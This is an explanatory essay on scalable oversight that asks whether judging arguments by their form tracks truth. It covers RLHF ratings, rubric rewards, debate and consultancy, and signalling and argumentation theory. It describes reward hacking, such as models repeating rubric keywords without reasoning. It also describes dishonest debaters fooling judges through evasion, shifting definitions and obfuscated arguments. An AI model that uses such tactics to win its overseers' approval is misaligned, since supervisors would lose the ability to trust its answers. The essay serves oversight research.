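# Judging Arguments by Their Form: Does It Track Truth in the Oversight of AI?

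## What it means to judge an argument by its form

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when supervisors cannot fully check the work. These supervisors must still accept some answers and reject others. Most judge an argument by its form, that is, by whether the claim is precise, comes with honest doubts, and can be tested. Scientists referee papers partly on these criteria, and developers of language models now build them into training. Judging by form helps only to the extent that good form correlates with truth.

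A puzzle about ice shows how judging an argument by its form can give a different answer from understanding the problem. An ice cube with a large air bubble trapped inside it floats in a glass of water. Once all the ice has melted, is the water level higher, lower or unchanged? Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, who describe their work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in *Writeup*, chose questions like this one because smart, attentive judges often get them wrong while people who understand the problem reliably get them right.

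Suppose a judge who knows no physics reads two answers. The first is "The level rises. Once the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and displaces more water. The effect may be slight if the bubble is small, and anyone can check by marking the waterline and waiting." The second is "Same. It weighs what it weighs, hole or no hole, and that's the water it was pushing aside, so it sort of fills itself back in." The wording is illustrative, but the first answer follows a dishonest argument from the team's debates.

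The second answer is right. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the meltwater fills the same volume that the ice took up below the waterline. The first answer goes wrong at the word "displaces". When the air escapes, more of the ice sits under water, but the air pocket no longer takes up room there, and the two changes cancel. A judge who cannot see this can only go by the wording, and would easily prefer the first answer on that basis. The first answer even includes a test, which would refute it if the judge had the means and time to run it.

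One example is a hired physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Barnes and colleagues, who give this example, expect the same problem with an AI that has superhuman knowledge of physics and whose reward depends on human evaluations, even if that kind of reward works well for weaker models.

### Form features and surface style

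A form feature is a property of an argument that a reader can see without knowing whether its conclusion is true, such as a hedge, a precise definition, a stated test or a numbered set of steps. A form filter is any rule, rubric or habit of judgment that accepts or rewards arguments for their form features. A rater who finds careful-sounding answers more convincing is applying a form filter, even if unintentionally. The judge is the person or model that decides which argument wins.

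Three features matter most in oversight. The first is whether a claim is well-posed, meaning that people would agree on what would make it true or false. "The level rises by at least a millimetre" is well-posed, but "the ice affects the water" is not. The second is whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Most well-posed claims are also falsifiable, but some are not. For example, "the water in a certain glass rose by a millimetre one night in 1850" is well-posed, but no observation anyone can make now would refute it.

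A hedge is wording that marks uncertainty, such as "I am not sure" or "this may hold only for small samples". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) distinguishes weakeners (roughly, "I think it rises") from strengtheners ("it certainly rises") and plain statements ("it rises"). Only the weakeners are hedges. They can make a claim harder to falsify, since "the level may rise" is consistent with every possible outcome. A single glass of water can't refute "I am 80% sure it rises" either, but someone could collect a hundred such forecasts and check whether about eighty came true. A critic can therefore test a hedge with a number or a stated scope much more easily than a bare "may".

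An argument's form is different from its surface style, which includes length, vocabulary and layout. The clearest working definition of surface style comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two models' answers. LMSYS (2024), the group behind it, proposed adjusting the rankings for answer length and for the number of headers, bold elements and lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone. A short program can count headers, but only a reader who understands the answer can judge whether a claim is well-posed. A definition also helps readers check a claim, while bold type does not.

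In practice, an argument's form is hard to separate from its surface style. Answers with hedges and stated tests tend to be longer, so a judge who seems to favour testable claims may only be favouring length. Numbered steps belong to both categories, because they are a layout choice but also let a critic point to a specific step.

### Where form filters enter oversight

Human preference ratings are the oldest route by which judgments of form enter current language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard equation for the probability that a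 rater prefers answer A to answer B, σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the learned score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The rater gives no reason for the choice. In the running example, the question is who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advises checking a recent source. That answer is both correct and hedged, and the label doesn't record which property led the rater to choose it, so a reward model could learn to value either.

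Sometimes the filter is an outright instruction. OpenAI told the contractors who rated answers for its InstructGPT models to reward epistemic humility. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) suggests that this may be partly why the models hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

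A language model can take the rater's place. Developers give the judge model a prompt and some answers, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists the usual arrangements as pointwise (score one answer), pairwise (pick the better of two) and listwise (rank several). Developers use the verdicts to compare models, or to train them in place of human choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes model judges as increasingly replacing human annotation. With a model judge, the filter may be written into the prompt, or it may be an unwritten preference the model acquired during its own training. Researchers often grade a judge model by how well its verdicts correlate with human preferences, so if human raters are too easily swayed by good form, a judge model can score highly by sharing that bias.

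With rubric rewards, the filter is a written list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, based on a reference answer. The model in training then writes 16 answers, a judge model scores them against the rubric, and the scores determine the next update to the model. In one version, the judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, Σwc / Σw, where w is a criterion's weight. In another, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating out of ten.

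The criteria mix content with form. One sample question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its seven criteria include the right dose and also a step-by-step calculation, and the instructions for writing rubrics suggest items such as putting the explanation before the final answer. Under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to each category of criterion, an answer with the wrong dose that met the other six criteria would earn 4.3 points out of 5.3, or 81% of the full reward. (Most of those six concern content too, so form alone would not carry a bad answer that far.)

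The method has spread well beyond research prototypes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. They also describe a failure in which a model learns to repeat the rubric's keywords, writing "I have ensured safety" without doing the reasoning behind it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but what the designers wanted to measure does not improve.

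*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents argue against each other. Both see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both are trained on the verdicts. After training, developers can use an agent's answer without running the debate. In the paper's example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Even a judge who would never have thought of passports now has only one narrow point to settle. The scheme depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper calls an empirical claim. Form matters because the judge rules on the debaters' statements,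 and because some versions of the rules make debaters commit to precise claims.

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge, who can usually ask questions, decides whether to believe it. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, a practice that the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* traces to experiments with competitive human debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares the two protocols for judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. In consultancy, nobody points out the flaws in a smooth case, so one would expect the argument's form to influence the judge more than in debate.

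AI-written peer review applies the same idea to whole papers. A language model reads a manuscript, typically along with the journal's or conference's reviewing criteria, and writes comments and perhaps a score. Editors use the review to help decide what to publish, and authors use it to revise. It becomes a matter of AI oversight when AI systems write the papers, because the review may then be the main check on their research. Reviewers, whether human or AI, seldom rerun the experiments. They rely on the text, and a paper can have a sharply stated hypothesis or a frank section on limitations whether or not its result is real.

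### The case for asking for good form

The best argument for form filters starts from the premise that form and truth are separate. It depends on legibility, meaning how easily a reader can see what a claim is based on and how to check it. A wrong claim can be very legible, but it is then fairly harmless because somebody can correct it.

In the ice example, a reader who doubts the crisp, wrong answer can ask whether "displaces" counts the air or only the ice, or whether the waterline in an actual glass moves. Either question exposes the mistake. The clumsy answer happens to be right, but a reader who doubts it would have to guess at the reasoning behind "it sort of fills itself back in", respond to that guess, and then be told they had misunderstood. Most people give up before that, so the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted, and the same would have happened if it had been wrong.

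Readers can also assess each part of a legible claim separately. A reader can accept that the ice sinks lower once the air escapes and still reject the step from there to a rising water level. A legible claim can also be uncertain. "Somewhere between no change and two millimetres" is very uncertain but easy to check. The problem is claims whose meaning changes when someone challenges them. So a form filter could be useful even if it is bad at identifying true claims at the time, provided it admits claims that other people can correct later.

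The case for judging an argument by its form depends mostly on someone later checking whether its conclusion is true. This often happens among scientists with rivals, but it mostly doesn't in preference training or rubric training. There, the verdict goes straight into the model's next update and usually nobody goes back to check the answer, so a filter that makes sense as a first step becomes the final decision.

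A claim can also look legible without being legible. Barnes and colleagues found several reasonable readings of "the iceberg's displacement", which sounds like a technical term with a fixed meaning. A dishonest debater could switch between them depending on which part of the argument was under attack. A judge who wants checkable claims therefore has to do some checking to know whether a claim qualifies.

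### False passes and false rejections

A claim can be right or wrong and well or badly put, so filtering claims by form alone has four possible outcomes.

| | Well put | Badly put |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right** | The filter accepts a correct claim | **False rejection**: the filter turns away a correct claim ("Same. It weighs what it weighs...") |
| **Wrong** | **False pass**: the filter accepts a wrong claim ("The level rises. Once the air escapes...") | The filter turns away a wrong claim |

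When a judge has to choose between one right answer and one wrong one, every mistake is both a false pass and a false rejection. A judge who picks the crisp but wrong answer about the ice also rejects the right one. Scoring answers one at a time separates the two errors. A strict rubric may pass few wrong claims but reject many right ones, and a lenient rubric may do the opposite, so evaluating a rubric requires both error rates. For example, a filter that accepts everything never makes a false rejection, but it passes every wrong claim.

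False rejections are probably harder to notice than false passes. A false pass leaves a definite claim that someone may eventually refute, but few people search the discarded claims for good ones. False rejections may not be rare, either. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano think that human experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

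In training, both errors also change what the judge will see next. A false pass rewards the model for a wrong answer in good form, and a false rejection gives it a reason to drop a right answer it cannot present well. Barnes and Christiano expect any incentive scheme without access to the true answers to favour what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model believes is best. A supervisor can see whether a claim is well presented but has to guess whether it is right. The accuracy of that guess is limited by how much more often right claims are well presented than wrong ones.

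## When good form is evidence of truth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a judge learns when a claim passes a form filter:

odds(true | pass) = odds(true) × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

The odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how often a form filter accepts true claims divided by how often it accepts false ones. If the ratio is 1, the judge learns nothing from a claim passing the filter, and if it is below 1, good form is evidence against the claim.

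### A filter applied to 1,000 claims

Suppose a judge uses a filter to sort 1,000 claims, half of them true. The filter accepts 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Then a persuasive system learns to present false claims so well that 78% of them pass.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims accepted | 400 | 400 |
| False claims accepted | 150 | 390 |
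| Share of accepted claims that are true | 73% | 51% |
| True claims rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Share of rejected claims that are true | 22% | 48% |

The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.03, so a claim that passes the filter is barely more likely to be true than one picked at random. The filter still rejects the same 100 true claims. The judge may not notice the problem, because the acceptance rate has risen from 55% to 79%, which looks as if the claims have improved.

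The system might also improve badly worded true claims. If it raised their pass rate to 98%, the filter would reject only 10 of them, but just 56% of the accepted claims would be true. Writing help for everyone therefore reduces false rejections but also makes good form weaker evidence of truth.

The starting odds also matter. If only one claim in ten is true, the original filter accepts 80 true claims and 270 false ones, so 23% of the claims it accepts are true. Hard questions with many tempting wrong answers are probably closer to this case than to an even split.

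### Why the ratio depends on cost

The likelihood ratio for precise wording depends on how much effort the wording takes for writers who are right and for writers who are wrong. The standard model comes from the economist Michael Spence, who described in 1973 how an action that takes money or effort can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) apply the model to short coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid with a price and a written proposal. In their version, able workers find it easier to tailor their proposals, so they put in more effort. Anyone could improve their chances by trying harder, but only able workers find it worthwhile. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between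 tailoring and ability in that period. They also find that tailoring stopped predicting successful work once language models were in wide use.

The same reasoning applies to arguments. Suppose a writer will spend up to 10 units of effort to get a claim accepted. Putting the claim in good form takes 2 units if it is right and 15 if it is wrong, because a writer who is wrong has to invent definitions and steps that hold together. Only writers who are right will do it. If a language model cuts the 15 units to 3, writers who are wrong will do it too, and readers can no longer use good form to tell the two groups apart.

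In this example, good form is informative because 10 lies between the two costs. It would be just as informative if the cost to honest writers were zero instead of 2 units. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove more generally, for models of animal signals, that an honest signal can cost nothing or even benefit the animal that sends it. According to Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. So adding compulsory sections to a template does not make a filter more informative if they burden everyone equally.

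A language model can defend a false answer about as fluently and easily as a true one. Any remaining difference in difficulty has to come from the content, since a false account is more likely to contradict known facts or the writer's own earlier statements. Hedges and numbered steps are therefore likely to lose their value as evidence sooner than detailed answers to unexpected questions. But contradictions help a judge identify a false account only if the judge can notice them.

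When good form is easy to imitate, people who don't imitate it are also hurt. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI cover-letter tool that Freelancer.com launched in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it, and how well a letter was tailored to the job became a weaker predictor of callbacks, even for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on reputation scores from past work. Track records are harder to fake, but Cui and colleagues point out that relying on them may favour established workers over newcomers. Judges of arguments who relied on track records would similarly risk rejecting good arguments from newcomers.

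### Gaming and improvement

So far, the writer has started with a claim and then decided how to present it. A reward for good form might also lead the writer to find better claims. Strategic classification studies how people respond when they know a rule will score them, so it bears on whether this happens. *Strategic Classification* (2015) is about gaming, which it describes as methods that break no rules but give an unintended advantage. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that some of the effort people put into a score is what the evaluator wants. For example, a student who studies for a test gets a better mark and also learns the material.

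In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features those actions raise. In their classroom example, the features are a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone, but the faster way to raise both, because matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. With the right weights on the two marks, the student's best plan is to spend all the time studying.

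Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The replacement then takes only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes altogether. The student can always do better by replacing studying with cheating and copying, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can produce the effort the evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum of the features can too. So if every weighted sum fails, a more complex formula will also fail. The evaluator has to find a new feature that cheating doesn't raise so easily, or make cheating harder.

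In oversight, studying corresponds to working out the right answer, and cheating to adding definitions, hedges and tests to whichever answer comes easiest. Asking for several features at once can help only if being right makes them easier to produce together. Someone who understands the ice puzzle can use the same knowledge to state the final water level, predict what a marked glass will show and answer follow-up questions. A rubric doesn't help in this way if all its items are easy to fake, however its designers weight them.

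Hiding the scoring rule is a weak defence. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can learn about a rule by watching the decisions it produces. A model in training gets many such decisions, so it could learn a judge's preferences without seeing the rubric.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by their causal effects. Gaming changes the score but not the quality the evaluator cares about, while improvement changes both. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the policy raises skill. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions don't change their skill, even though contributions and skill are correlated in both cases.

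This suggests the rule of thumb that rewarding a feature improves the target only if producing the feature itself improves the target. Miller and colleagues show that the rule has exceptions, because people may also choose to change what causes the feature. For example, faking a convincing history of contributions might be more work than learning to program and then contributing. In that case the reward raises people's skill even though making the contributions teaches them nothing.

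Features of form differ in whether asking for them makes an answer more accurate. Writing out a calculation step by step can expose a slip, so asking for the steps may help. Naming a test helps if the writer runs it before answering. Adding a bare "may" makes a claim more likely to be true only because the claim now says less, so a filter that rewards hedges could increase the share of true claims while making them less useful.

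A correlation between form and accuracy in past answers does not show which of these effects a reward will have. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably produce improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships between the features and the target.

### Does a falsifiable claim deserve more belief?

Falsifiability has stronger philosophical support than most features of form. Popper (1957), in *Science*, proposes it as the mark of a scientific theory, which must rule out some conceivable observation. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that starlight would bend near the sun, and measurements at the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Alfred Adler's psychology made no prediction that could be refuted in this way. Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory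 could explain both by feelings of inferiority, so neither case could count against it.

Popper did not offer falsifiability as a test of truth. He says in the lecture that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. A filter for falsifiability would reject those insights along with the rest of their theories.

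The best-known objection comes from Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*. Flat-Earthers, astrologers and builders of perpetual motion machines all satisfy Popper's criterion if they will name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. Even a claim that has failed its tests gets a false pass, because the failure proves that it was testable. Laudan concludes that testability "entails nothing whatever about belief-worthiness". The criterion may also falsely reject "there are atoms", whose status it leaves unclear because no single observation could refute the claim, despite the strong evidence for it.

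Defenders of Popper reply that people must also act on the result of a test. Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, agrees with Laudan that creationist claims are testable, such as that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. But he considers creationism a pseudoscience because of how creationists respond to the geological evidence, for example by saying that God made the world look old to test people's faith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, Popper similarly held that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept that it has been falsified.

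This reply is convincing, but it means that a judge can't assess a claim from its wording alone, and that a falsifiable claim helps only if somebody runs the test. Falsifiability is even further from actual testing in Popper's later statements, which the encyclopedia describes as treating it purely as a matter of logic. In that sense, a claim can be falsifiable even if nobody could carry out the test. The earlier example of a water level in 1850 would then qualify, although it is no use to a supervisor today.

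In the example of 1,000 claims, the share of accepted claims that are true depends on how many the judge tests. With the persuasive system in use, the filter accepts 400 true claims and 390 false ones. Suppose each comes with a test that true claims always survive and that catches 90% of false ones. If the judge runs every test, only 39 false claims remain, and 91% of the surviving claims are true. If the judge runs a tenth of the tests, about 355 false claims remain and the share is 53%, compared with 51% without any testing.

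Occasional tests could still deter false claims if the penalty for failing one is large enough. When the judge runs a tenth of the tests, a false claim has a 9% chance of being caught. If acceptance is worth 10 units, the penalty has to be above 100 units to deter false claims. A smaller penalty could be enough if the judge ran more tests.

### Arguments with the same form and different strength

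Popper also held that a confirmed prediction counts for little unless the result would have been surprising without the theory. This is again a point about likelihood ratios. Adler's theory fits whatever a patient does, so that behaviour is about as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, and the ratio stays near 1.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) applies this approach to everyday arguments, especially those that textbooks list as fallacies. One is the argument from ignorance. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" sounds absurd, but "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed" also relies on missing evidence and can be a good argument.

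Let T be the hypothesis that the drug is toxic and e the observation of a toxic effect. The strength of the argument is the probability that the drug is safe given that no effect appeared:

P(¬T | ¬e) = P(¬e | ¬T)P(¬T) / [P(¬e | ¬T)P(¬T) + P(¬e | T)P(T)]

Suppose the drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a trial finds no effect in 95% of safe drugs. If the trial would detect 90% of toxic drugs, a clean result makes the drug about 90% likely to be safe. If the trial has only a few patients and would detect 10% of toxic drugs, the same result makes the drug only about 51% likely to be safe. The argument is worded identically in both cases, so a judge who doesn't know how sensitive the trial was can't tell whether the argument is strong or nearly worthless. Hahn and Oaksford similarly explain that the ghost argument is weak because existing tests are poor at detecting ghosts and the prior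 probability that ghosts exist is low.

An argument can have perfect logical form and still give nobody a reason to change their mind. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, since the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true, but it is circular. Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced someone ends up from how much the argument changed their belief, and suggest the likelihood ratio as one measure of that change. For a circular argument the ratio is 1, which means no change.

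One objection to this account is that people rarely have exact probabilities for their premises. Hahn and Oaksford answer that a rough scale with five values is often enough, and that a judge can check whether the conclusion changes if the numbers change. They don't claim to have a complete theory of argument strength.

The bigger difficulty for oversight is getting the probabilities. Someone has to know how sensitive the trial was, and a judge who resorts to form usually doesn't. At best, the judge can rely on how well arguments of that form have done on average. A persuasive system can then choose weak arguments of that form, such as one based on a trial with too few patients, and the judge will trust them as much as strong ones.

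### What argument maps leave out

Argument maps are meant to make form more useful for judging arguments. They break an argument into premises and conclusions, usually drawn as boxes or circles with arrows between them, so that critics can attack a particular premise or step. They suit the ice puzzle, where the wrong answer depends on one bad inference about displacement.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* that almost no real disagreement is a chain of deductive steps. Even if everyone agrees that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy, they can't tell whether a lockdown was a bad idea until someone estimates the damage and the benefits and how to weigh them. The conclusion is also a matter of probability, which a map of deductive steps hides. Alexander worries that people who use such maps will learn to look for one faulty step and claim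 to have won.

Deductive steps can mislead in the other direction too. A judge might find each step of a ten-step argument 95% likely to be sound, given the ones before it, and accept the conclusion because no step looks weak. The chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%.

One response is to add probabilities to the map. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* describes how Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, can represent two kinds of attack. An undercutter makes a premise irrelevant, so belief in the conclusion returns to where it was before the argument. For example, pointing out that the air pocket no longer takes up room in the water undercuts the claim that the level rises. A rebuttal pushes belief below that starting point. A marked glass showing an unchanged waterline would rebut the same claim.

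Using probabilities addresses Alexander's complaint about deductive steps, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities. Alexander recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect things to change slowly. Nobody had a fact wrong or committed a fallacy. A Bayesian network could represent this disagreement as different probabilities on the same link, but a judge could not determine from the network which one to use.

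## Debate rules that demand precise claims, and how wrong arguments still satisfy them

An argument map only records an argument's steps. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to attack the weakest step, and the rules can make a debater state that step precisely. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules under which debate would reliably favour the truth. People took the place of the AI debaters. One honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a wrong answer by whatever means seemed likely to work. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

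The team later screened for judges who would reason carefully but couldn't check the physics. Each judge had to get all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

Whenever the dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules and tried again. They had planned statistical comparisons but dropped them for this faster process, so the trials are better evidence that a trick can fool careful judges than of how often it does.

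### Evasion and misleading implications

In the first debates, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not judge reliably. When the honest debater asked an awkward question, the dishonest one could pretend not to understand it, complain that it was badly specified, or reply with a new question. Judges then lost track of which objections were still unanswered. Asking for a clearer question usually looks careful, so a judge who values precision could easily reward a debater who does it to avoid answering.

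The team responded with a fixed structure. Both debaters state an answer and a few supporting claims at the same time, and then object to each other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed claim, with the debaters supporting their positions with narrower claims, and later rounds repeat the process. The judge decides the debate on the final round, when the dispute should be small enough to understand. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a clear lie loses the debate and a claim both sides accept counts as true.

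A debater can still mislead the judge with claims that are all true. In the ice puzzle, it is true that the ice sits lower once the air escapes, and that ice below the waterline displaces water. Together, these claims suggest that the water level rises, but an opponent who has to attack one of them has nothing false to attack. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both debaters have claimed. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion.

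### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

The fixed structure made another trick easier to see. Suppose a debater claims that five primes lie between 0 and 10, when only four do (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. If challenged, the debater can defend the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7. Both claims are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total counts 5 twice, and a round about either claim alone won't expose this.

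Most readers would notice the problem with primes, but it is much harder to notice with an unfamiliar term such as "the iceberg's displacement". The judge couldn't rule against everyone who was vague, because honest debaters had only about 250 characters to explain a difficult concept and were often vague too. A strict rule would have caused many false rejections.

The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the opponent is attacking. In the example, the opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers yes, the opponent attacks the addition. If it answers no, the opponent attacks the claim that there are two primes in that range. If several copies give different answers, the opponent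 can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time.

The same method works on the ice puzzle. Once the copy says whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air pocket, the opponent knows whether to attack the claim that the displacement increases or the inference from that increase to a rising water level.

The human debaters used substitutes because a person can't be saved and copied. Under one rule, a debater surprised by an answer could restart the debate from the point where the opponent first used the term. Another rule brought in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point. The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. In theory, it greatly enlarges the set of problems that debate can settle, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

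### Scoring hedges

Debate rules have to let an honest debater be unsure without rewarding false confidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge awards the debate to whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. The dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training on wins would teach models to exaggerate.

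Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating what they believe. A standard example is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to the actual outcome. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
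| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.251 |
| 98% (honest) | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The debater who says 99.99% scores slightly better 98% of the time, but loses so much the other 2% that an honest debater scores higher on average. The score also penalises needless caution. A debater who believes 98% but says 80% to seem modest does worse than either of the others, whereas a form filter that rewards any hedge would favour that debater.

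The score depends on an outcome, though, and on questions that nobody can check directly, the judge's verdict on the final claim has to serve as that outcome. If the judge is wrong, the rule rewards debaters for predicting the judge's mistake.

Giving each claim a separate probability can also omit something a debater knows. An honest debater may be certain that claims A and B can't both be true but not know which is false. Giving each claim 50% doesn't show that they conflict. The team therefore let debaters state probabilities that depend on earlier answers, so a debater could say that B has no chance of being true if A is.

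### True and precise claims that leave the judge wrong

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse a simple model in which every statement is precise, checkable and true. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Debaters take turns revealing one feature each, and the judge updates by Bayes' theorem. Lying is pointless because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge's one weakness is that it ignores the fact that debaters choose which features to reveal in order to win.

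If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, the debate produces the truth, because the honest debater can reveal everything relevant. With just one relevant feature too many, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey construct several kinds of question where this sort of failure occurs:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine is safe only if all six of its parts work, and each debater has five turns. The honest debater shows that five parts work, while the opponent talks about something else. A judge who gives the unseen part a 50% chance of working ends up only 50% sure that the machine is safe.
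- On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides. Imagine a lamp that any of a dozen switches can turn on or off. A judge who assumes that the unseen switches are probably down will be confident that the lamp is lit, then confident that it is dark, as the debaters reveal one raised switch after another. Whoever speaks last wins.
- A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising unlikely problems, each of which has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater has to spend a turn on every solution and may never get to the main point.

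Debate works better when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as survey answers from unconnected people. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the order in which the pieces are presented. If both sides present their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop once the losing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result. Even then, an error remains if the evidence that neither side had time to present favours one answer.

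The model also suggests that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order. A judge can check for this without knowing the right answer.

Real debaters can make broader claims than the model allows, and Kovařík and Carey think this matters to whether debate works. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar. Their later claims must fit these commitments, and they continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. Cross-examination also depends on such commitments. They help only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's story goes wrong.

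### One false step among many

Barnes and Christiano found that honest debaters often don't know which step of a wrong argument fails. In one case, Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure that an argument based on Bernoulli's principle was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so the wrong side would have won. The team calls this an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flawed step, even though both may know the conclusion is false.

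For example, computers can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of those two claims must be false. To show which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which may be far beyond the computing power of either side. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can divide the chosen range again and repeat the argument.

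More checking by the judge helps very little. Suppose a wrong argument has 100 steps and only one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, all ten steps pass, as they would in a sound argument. If the judge began 50% confident in the argument, ten successful checks should raise that only to about 53%. So even when every step is precise and falsifiable, a judge can test a fair number of them and learn little about the conclusion.

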